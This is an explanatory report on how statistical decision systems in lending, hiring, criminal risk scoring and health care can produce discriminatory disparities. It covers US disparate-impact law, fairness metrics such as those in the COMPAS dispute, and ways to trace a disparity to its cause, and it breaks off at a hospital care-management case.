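# How AI decision systems amplify discrimination, and how to find the cause

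## What it means for an AI system to discriminate

Algorithmic discrimination is unequal treatment of a group of people, or unequal harm to it, that results from the output of a computer system. Most of these systems are statistical models, which are programs that find patterns in past records and use them to predict something about a new person, such as whether she will repay a loan or do well in a job. Banks, employers, welfare agencies, hospitals and police forces use the predictions to decide about people, or to help their staff decide, partly because they have so many decisions to make. Google, for example, received more than 3 million job applications in 2024, according to Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In this report, a deployed decision is a real decision about a person that an AI output makes or influences, such as a rejection, a flag or a referral.

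The worry about such decisions starts with the training records, because a model trained on a bank's old files learns from whatever the bank did, including decisions the bank would now disown. Past prejudice in the files is one possible source of discrimination, but often not the main one.

### One loan application, step by step

Dolores Quinn, an invented applicant, is a 34-year-old hospital cleaner who asks a bank for $9,000 to buy a used car. The bank built its AI system from records of 80,000 car loans it made between 2017 and 2023. If its loan officers used to turn away good applicants from Quinn's part of town, those records include few people like her.

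The bank then chose "ninety days behind on payments within two years" as its label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. This label can measure willingness and ability to repay differently for different groups, for instance if branch staff phone customers in one group before a late payment goes on file but don't phone those in another. The bank next chose the inputs, the facts about each borrower that the model may use: income, months in the present job, existing debts and postal code. Some inputs, called proxy inputs, carry information about race or sex without naming it, as a postal code does in a segregated city.

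During training, a program adjusts the weight on each input until the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average across all 80,000 files. The average fit can be excellent even when the model predicts badly for a group that accounts for 3% of the files.

The finished model gives Quinn a score of 0.14, meaning a 14% chance of default. Among most applicants with that score, the true risk may be 14%, but among applicants like her it may be only 9%. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.12, so it refuses Quinn. Lowering the cut-off would turn away more people who would have repaid, while raising it would lead to more loans that default. Wherever the bank sets it, the wrongful refusals may fall mostly on one group.

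A loan officer sees that the system recommends declining Quinn's application, and can overrule it. Officers may do so only for applicants who remind them of themselves. This officer lets the refusal stand, so the bank records a refusal with no repayment history. Nobody at the bank will find out whether Quinn would have repaid, and the bank will train its next model on records with the same information missing.

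Any one of these steps could have produced the refusal, and each needs a different remedy. Deleting the postal code won't correct a bad label, and neither change will stop officers from overruling the system selectively. Counting refusals by group can show the bank that there is a gap, but not which step to repair.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected trait is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, covers race, sex, color, religion and national origin (National Women's Law Center, 2026). Other federal statutes cover age and disability. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause and whether or not it can be justified. Showing that a disparity is discriminatory therefore takes further argument.

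US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as a lender would by adding three points of risk to every woman's score. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. The rule is the same for everyone, but fewer women can meet it, so it is lawful only if the business needs it.

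A claim of disparate impact usually fits an AI system better than a claim of intentional discrimination, because few developers use race as an input and a model has no motive for a plaintiff to prove. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over AI screening of job applicants, the judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, as Manasturean recounts.

The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both kept Black workers out of better jobs. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited the requirements anyway.

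Congress wrote the resulting test into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out its three steps from the statutory text. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that would serve the same purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

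Suppose a delivery firm's screening model passes 40% of the men who apply and 24% of the women. A rejected woman has to show that the model causes the gap, rather than, say, an earlier license requirement. The firm answers with evidence that high scorers make better drivers. She replies that the same model picks equally good drivers and passes more women when it is trained to predict completed deliveries instead of supervisors' ratings. Each of her arguments depends on a technical finding about one part of the system. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, if the elements of a process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the claimant may challenge the whole process as one practice. This provision seems well suited to opaque models, though Congress wrote it long before them.

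### Where federal enforcement stands in late 2026

The three-step test is still law, but the federal agencies that used to enforce it have largely stopped doing so. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). By September 2025 there were reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, would end investigations based on disparate impact alone, according to the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott's *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance*. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers programs receiving federal money.

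On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, issued the fullest statement of the administration's legal case. In an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, it declared the commission's reading of Title VII unconstitutional. The office argued mainly that nearly every hiring requirement burdens some group, so an employer who is liable for disparities alone will start hiring by race to avoid them. Its example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, so its opinion keeps the three steps but changes how hard each one is to meet.

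| Step | Statute since 1991 | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Claimant shows that a particular practice causes it | Claimant needs facts pointing to causation already in the complaint, and proof later |
| Justification | Employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | Employer shows that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful; tests and background checks enjoy a presumption in their favor |
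| Alternative | Claimant identifies a less harmful practice that the employer refuses to adopt | Claimant also proves that it is equally effective, cost included |

An AI screening score would probably pass the test in the middle row easily, since almost any score that predicts something about job performance is "helpful". The test in the top row may be harder for applicants to meet. A rejected applicant seldom knows which model rejected her, let alone which part of it produced the gap, yet she would have to plead facts about causation before she could compel the employer to disclose its records.

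There is good reason to doubt that courts will accept all of this. *Griggs* is the obvious obstacle, because the Court ruled for the workers despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court did not rest its decision on them.

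The 1991 Act is a second difficulty for the opinion. In 1989, the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* had required claimants to isolate the specific practice behind a disparity and had lightened the employer's burden of justification. Congress kept the requirement but reversed the change to the employer's burden. On alternatives, it told courts to apply the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The opinion nonetheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must match the original on cost, though the point is arguable because the cited passage quotes a 1988 plurality opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed" in a July 1 statement. In the administration's favor, the Supreme Court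 had just limited a comparable results test for voting rights to cases that support a strong inference of intent, in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). The opinion relies heavily on that decision, and the Court may be willing to extend it.

For now the opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. It is neither a judgment nor a change in the statute, so workers can still sue. But the agencies have kept withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, renounced such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

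The larger target was the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has justified it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw the guidelines. On December 8 the commission voted 2-1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

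On the same day, the commission voted 2-1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category, which it had done since 1966. These figures rarely proved discrimination by themselves, but NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes them as among the first things investigators looked at. The agency will now have less information for deciding where to start an investigation, though Lucas says it can still subpoena such data during one.

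That leaves private claimants and the states. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not eliminate claims under state law. New York applies its own three-step standard, and New Jersey had already adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate impact under its state law. It is unclear how secure the state-law route is, because the 2025 executive order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such rules.

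The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a change that is neutral on its face amounts to intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer who measures a gap in a screening model and retrains the model to shrink it could therefore face a claim from the group that the change disadvantages. Not measuring the gap doesn't protect an employer from private suits or state agencies. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing.

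### Reproducing, enlarging and creating a disparity

People who say that an AI system "amplifies discrimination" may mean that it reproduces an existing disparity, enlarges one, or creates a new one. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 60% of applicants from group A and 48% from group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. A model that approves the same percentages reproduces the disparity, and one that approves 62% and 44% enlarges it to 18 points. If the officers approved applicants with and without foreign degrees at the same rate, but the model approves 57% of one group and 45% of the other, the model has created a new disparity.

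In the strict sense, a system amplifies a disparity only when it produces a larger one than a stated baseline. The baseline may be the earlier human process, the training data or the true outcomes, and a system can amplify a disparity relative to one baseline but not another. In the invented figures below, a new model refuses 20% of group A and 30% of group B. The records exaggerate group B's defaults because staff logged its late payments more strictly than group A's.

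| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model: share refused | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Loan officers before it: share refused | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| Training data: share of past borrowers marked as defaulting | 14% | 20% | 6 |
| True outcomes: share who would default if the bank lent to all | 18% | 20% | 2 |

The model's disparity is a third smaller than the loan officers', but four points larger than the disparity in its training data and eight points larger than the true disparity. A bank that advertises the model as fairer than its staff and a critic who accuses it of amplifying discrimination could both cite this table correctly.

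The baselines serve different purposes. The earlier process matters most when deciding whether to switch the model off, because the officers would then make the decisions again. Comparison with the training data isolates the disparity the model added to what was already in the records. True outcomes come closest to what most people mean by fairness in lending, but they are the hardest to get because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The comparison also depends on whether the gap is measured overall or by branch. If the 15-point gap came from a few branches, and the model now applies a 10-point gap in every branch, most applicants from group B may be worse off than they were.

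Under Title VII, the legal test is whether a practice causes an unjustified disparity, not whether it amplifies an earlier one. A model that merely reproduces its predecessor's gap can therefore fail the test. Amplification also does not prove a violation, since an employer may be able to justify the larger gap.

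## Measuring the gap and comparing it with the earlier process

To measure a disparity in a system's errors, an investigator needs to know what the system predicted for each person and what then happened. Sorting people by both gives a two-by-two table, and the usual error statistics are ratios of the numbers in it. The most disputed table of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score that Northpointe (now equivant) developed to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

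In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. The scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats medium and high scores alike, as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, and reports these counts:

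| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS used new arrests as the outcome. A new arrest is not the same as a new crime, but the arithmetic works the same way for any outcome. Much of the argument depends on the difference in the base rate of new arrests, which was 51% among Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% among white defendants (966 of 2,454).

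### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favorable result, such as an interview, a loan or a low risk score. An investigator can compute it without knowing any later outcomes, so it is usually the first number available and sometimes the only one. In Broward County, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants got a low risk score.

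Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate for employment as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The delivery firm in the earlier example passes 24% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 0.60, which is below that threshold. The rule has never applied to criminal courts, but the same calculation for COMPAS gives 0.63.

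The EEOC has voted to rescind the four-fifths rule and other standards, according to TrustList, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the rescission as a final rule. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. Before the vote, National Law Review reported that, according to the EEOC, the rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers and auditors will probably keep computing the ratio, because disparate-impact liability remains in the statute and the calculation takes a minute.

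The ratio can mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose a benefits agency's system clears 98% of claimants in group A and 94% in group B. The ratio of clearance rates is 0.96, which is close to parity. But the system refers 2% of group A and 6% of group B for fraud investigation, so claimants in group B are three times as likely to be referred. For fraud flags and similar penalties, the person measuring the gap should compare how often each group receives the penalty.

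### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

A gap in selection rates doesn't show whether the predictions were right. ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had wrongly flagged. This rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had scored low, was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for Black defendants.

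Northpointe divided the same 805 and 349 errors by the number of people flagged in each group, meaning those with medium or high scores. This gives the false discovery rate, which was 37% for Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for white defendants (349 of 854). A flag was therefore wrong about as often in either group. Based on this analysis, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias (equivant, *Response to ProPublica*).

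Northpointe also objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the gap grows if only "high" scores count. By that measure, Black defendants without a new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Criminal history doesn't explain the whole gap either. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend in the data, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offenses and the severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Proxy inputs could produce this gap even if COMPAS didn't use race as an input.

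Other defenders of COMPAS relied on calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated between Black and white defendants, but it was not calibrated between women and men. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

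Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a score, but it is weak protection against discrimination. Suppose half the loan applicants in one neighborhood have a 10% risk of default and the other half a 30% risk. A lender who looks only at the address gives them all a score of 20%. About 20% of them would default, so the score is calibrated. With a cut-off of 15%, the lender refuses the entire neighborhood, including the half it would have accepted if it had looked at their incomes.

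### Why both standards cannot hold at once

Northpointe could not have satisfied its critics with a better but still imperfect score. Chouldechova showed that no imperfect score can equalize both error rates and the false discovery rate across groups whose base rates differ. The proof uses simple arithmetic on the two-by-two table of predictions and outcomes.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. Let FPR and FNR stand for the false positive and false negative rates. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, which is one minus the false discovery rate. The system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the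 outcome gives the false positive rate. N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The COMPAS counts fit the equation exactly, apart from rounding:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Black figure divided by white | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

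If the two groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, the second and third columns would match, and only the first would differ. The false positive rate for Black defendants would then have to be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. No change to the score could remove that gap while keeping PPV and the false negative rate equal across the groups.

The actual ratio was 1.91, so the base rates explain only part of it. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, an effect partly offset by its slightly better precision for Black defendants. The difference in detection rates isn't necessarily a separate flaw. Chouldechova notes that when precision is equal, a group with a higher base rate will generally have more false positives and fewer false negatives.

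A court could instead keep PPV equal and make the false positive rates match, but then the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%, which would make the score nearly useless for them. It could also give up equal PPV, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases, because small departures from equal PPV allow much more balanced error rates.

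Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that needs no cut-off. They consider three conditions on a score that estimates probabilities:

- Within each group, the score is calibrated.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

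All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Suppose people with the outcome average a score of y in both groups, and people without it average x. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Two different values of p can satisfy that equation only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

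The conflict is large with realistic numbers. If the base rates are 50% and 30% and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.60 in both groups, people without the outcome must average 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. Accepting approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data come close to one of the two exceptions. A panel of judges who estimated risks would face the same conflict, so an investigator can't treat it as a flaw of the software alone.

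### Choosing what to compare

One way for an organization to choose between the incompatible standards is to work out whom each error harms. Chouldechova considers a policy under which flagged defendants get a longer penalty. If a court held every flagged defendant for 30 extra days, Black defendants who had no new arrest would spend on average 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who had none (30 × the difference in false positive rates). Equal false discovery rates would not remove that difference. If a flag brought drug treatment or job training instead, the false negative rate would matter more, since it is the share of people needing help who don't get it.

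*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) develops a serious objection to relying on false positive rates, which is that they depend on who is in the pool as well as on how the system treats them. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents on trivial charges, and all of them scored low and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29% (805 of 2,795), even though COMPAS would have treated no one differently and the police would have treated many people worse.

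A gap in false positive rates is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that a system discriminates. An investigator should report all the rates with the underlying counts, and the organization should say which error it most wants to equalize and why, as Amsterdam had to for a welfare-fraud model. It should do this before seeing the results, because otherwise it can usually find one measure on which its system looks fair.

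The underlying counts also need checking. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data that earlier researchers had repeated. ProPublica kept people in its data if it could follow them for two full years or if they had a new arrest within two years. It could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014 for two full years, so it kept only the 998 people from that period who had new arrests.

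Removing those 998 people lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and raises the false discovery rates to 45% and 51%. The false positive rates don't change, because they count only people without a new arrest. The corrected base rates are slightly further apart in relative terms, so the unavoidable part of the gap grows from a ratio of 1.63 to about 1.7. ProPublica's main finding still holds after Barenstein's correction, but COMPAS looks less reliable for everyone, because about half the people it flagged had no new arrest.

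### Small samples, combined groups and missing data

A small employer can fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and a screening model passes each of them with a probability of 50%, regardless of sex. In about 46% of such rounds, one sex's selection rate will be below four-fifths of the other's. A large employer can pass the rule despite a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply and the model passes 40% of the men and 34% of the women, the ratio is 0.85, but 3,000 fewer women than men get through.

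The Code of Federal Regulations allows agencies to find adverse impact from a smaller difference that is both statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger one based on small numbers. When the numbers are too small, agencies may also consider results from a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere. Using results from elsewhere suits AI systems well, since a vendor often sells one model to many employers who each have too few applicants to test it.

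Testing one trait at a time can hide a disparity that affects a combination of traits. In this invented example, 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

| Number who pass | Men | Women | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 50 | 60 | 55% |
| Black applicants | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Average pass rate | 55% | 50% | |

Women pass at 91% of the men's rate, and Black applicants pass at 91% of the white applicants' rate, so the model satisfies the four-fifths rule on both sex and race. But Black women pass at only 67% of the rate of the most successful groups. An employer who kept separate totals for race and sex would miss this gap. Counting each combination of race and sex reveals it, though each added trait makes the groups smaller and chance differences more common. An investigator who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about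 one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike.

Some analyses leave out whole groups. The COMPAS debate was almost entirely about Black and white defendants, although the county's records also included Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) focused on Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them.

Often the organization has no record of group membership. Many lenders don't ask applicants for their race, and NPR's report on the end of federal workforce reporting suggests that some employers will have less reason to organize such data. Investigators then commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose a system approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and the groups are the same size. If the investigator assigns one person in five to the wrong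 group at random, the measured rates will be 46% and 34%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Real errors are seldom random, so they can also make the gap look larger than it is. A good way to check the estimates is to ask a sample of applicants their race.

The old guidelines gave employers a reason to keep proper records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies could infer adverse impact from missing data if the employer also had too few workers from a group compared with the relevant labor market. Without that rule, an employer who fears a lawsuit has more to gain from not knowing whether its decisions have an adverse impact.

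### How much people discriminate without the system

Once investigators have measured a system's disparity, they need to know how people made the same decisions before it. For hiring, the best evidence comes from paired tests, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership. Since only the signal differs, it must explain any difference in the average response.

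Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the difference at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5% for Black names. The Black callback rate was therefore about 0.67 of the white rate, so these employers would have failed the four-fifths rule on identical résumés.

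Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger test in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest U.S. companies. Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points on average. Gao and colleagues cite a smaller figure of 1.6 points, after allowing for differences between employers and occupations. They used the same method on fourteen language models and found no significant preference for white names in any model released since 2024.

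Companies differ widely from the average. In the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. A vendor that compares its product with the national average may make the product look better than it is, because many of its customers' recruiters will have been fairer than average. For the worst fifth of companies, though, even a mediocre model could be an improvement.

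Paired tests also measure something narrower than an audit of real decisions, because they hold qualifications constant, while real applicants from two groups may differ in experience, education or where they heard about the job. A company should therefore compare a paired test of its model with a paired test of its recruiters, or the model's decisions about real applicants with the recruiters' decisions about the same applicants. It can't conclude that the model discriminates eight times as much because the model's gap among real applicants is 16 points and the gap in a field experiment is 2.

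A bank could make the second comparison by running last year's applications through its new model. It would have to set the cut-off so that the model approves as many people overall as the loan officers did. If the officers approved 54% and the model approves 90%, the gap will probably shrink simply because few applicants are refused. The bank would then be crediting the model with the effect of a more generous lending policy, which the officers could have applied too.

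### Outcomes that nobody observes

Approvals are fairly easy to compare in this way, but errors are much harder because the earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a court learns whether defendants stay out of trouble only if it releases them, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

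Missing outcomes affect most of the statistics in this section. If a bank refuses every applicant its model flags, it can see how many approved borrowers default, but it can't compute the false discovery rate because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can't compute the false positive or false negative rate either, because both require outcomes for everyone. A welfare agency that investigates everyone it flags can compute the false discovery rate, but it can't tell how much fraud it missed among the rest. ProPublica could fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix for COMPAS only because many defendants with high scores went free, and its figures describe only people who spent enough time out of jail to be followed.

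The missing outcomes can matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose a bank's officers approved 480 of 1,000 applicants from group B, and 72 of the 480 defaulted. If all 520 rejected applicants would have repaid, the group's base rate of default is 7.2%. If all 520 would have defaulted, it is 59.2%. Both extremes are implausible, but nothing in the bank's files rules them out.

Officers saw things that never went on file, so analysts are often wrong when they take the usual shortcut of assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded facts. For example, an applicant with a poor credit history may have won approval by bringing a letter from a new employer. If borrowers like her repay, the records will make a poor credit history look safer than it is. If officers demanded such reassurance only from group B, the distortion will be larger for that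 group.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this method, called contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges more or less at random, so both see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and the strict judge releases 70. The researcher has the model pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treats them as if they had been jailed. That leaves 70 people, the same number that the strict judge released, and the researcher knows what all of them did because they were actually released. If 7 of these 70 committed new crimes, against 10 of the strict judge's 70, the model chose better than the strict judge.

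Contraction can test how well a model would do if it jailed more people than the lenient judge, but it can't show what would have happened to the 10 people whom even that judge kept in jail. It also fails if the court sends harder cases to particular judges. A bank or employer can measure outcomes more directly by accepting a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing how they do. This costs some money in bad loans or poor hires, though far less than accepting everyone. Courts can't reasonably do the same, because they would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

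### Do algorithms narrow the gap or widen it?

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three other researchers used differences in judges' leniency to study bail in New York City. They trained a model on arrests between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They estimated that following the model could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. They also found that the city could have made such gains while reducing racial disparities.

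This is strong evidence that the judges were making avoidable mistakes. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a court used such a model, because the researchers simulated the releases. Judges can ignore a recommendation, and may do so more often for some defendants than for others. The judges may also have cared about outcomes that the model did not predict.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines automation that US lenders used in the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided government-backed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from highly automated financial technology companies, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned businesses rose. Differences in how businesses applied,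 or in their existing ties to banks, could not fully explain the pattern.

An unusual advantage of the design is that the lenders bore no credit risk, so fear of default is unlikely to explain the earlier gap. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about models that predict default. The banks had automated paperwork and removed a point at which staff could treat people differently. Unlike Dolores Quinn's bank, they had not used a model trained on old loans to judge risk.

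In hiring, the result depended on what the designers built the model to do. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested résumé-screening models on applications for professional jobs at a large company. A conventional model, trained to pick applicants who resembled past successes, selected people who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A second model gave extra credit to applicants whose outcomes were harder to predict, so that the company would learn how unfamiliar kinds of candidates turned out. Its picks were also more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, and they were more diverse.

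Both models learned from the same company's records, so the comparison is good evidence that automation does not inevitably widen the gap. The comparison has its own selective labels problem, because the company knew interview results only for people its recruiters had chosen to interview. The study also measured success by whether candidates received and accepted an offer, not by how well they did the job.

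The clearest example of a model that predicts better but widens the gap comes from credit. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther (2022) compared older statistical methods with machine learning on US mortgages. According to Gao and colleagues, the newer models were more accurate but increased disparities between racial groups, because borrowers did not benefit equally from the better predictions.

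An invented example shows how this can happen without any prejudice in the records. An old model gives 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B the same 10% risk of default, and the bank approves them all. A new model uses more detail and correctly separates them into people with a 5% risk and people with a 15% risk. The lower-risk category contains 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. With a cut-off of 12%, the bank refuses 40 people from group A and 60 from group B. The gap in approvals rises from zero to 20 points only because the new model is more accurate.

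Whether that is amplification depends on the baseline. The disparity has grown compared with the earlier process. It is also much larger than the 2-point difference in true default rates (9% and 11%), because a hard cut-off has turned a small difference in risk into a large difference in who gets a loan. The bank could defend each refusal as an accurate prediction, but a rejected applicant could ask whether a 12% cut-off is necessary and whether a recorded default means the same thing for both groups.

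## Checking what the system was trained to predict

The label, here a recorded default, may not mean the same thing for both groups. If staff at Dolores Quinn's bank kept one group's late payments off the record by phoning those borrowers first, the model would learn a difference in risk between equally reliable borrowers. This disparity would be an example of label choice bias, which arises when the label measures the quantity of interest differently for different groups.

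To check what a model was trained to predict, an investigator first writes down what the decision is for. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) calls this the ideal target. The investigator compares it with the variable the model predicts, then takes people from each group who have the same score and compares them on the ideal target, or on the best available measure of it. If one group is worse off at the same score, the training label is a likely cause. This is the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute, except that it uses an outcome other than the training label.

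The *Playbook* draws on work with dozens of organizations, mostly in health care, and describes a mismatched label as the most common cause of bias its writers found. They may have found it often partly because they were looking for it, but their best-known case is unusually well documented.

### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had a combination of data that outsiders rarely get for a commercial system: its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, its inputs, its label and the patients' later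 health records.

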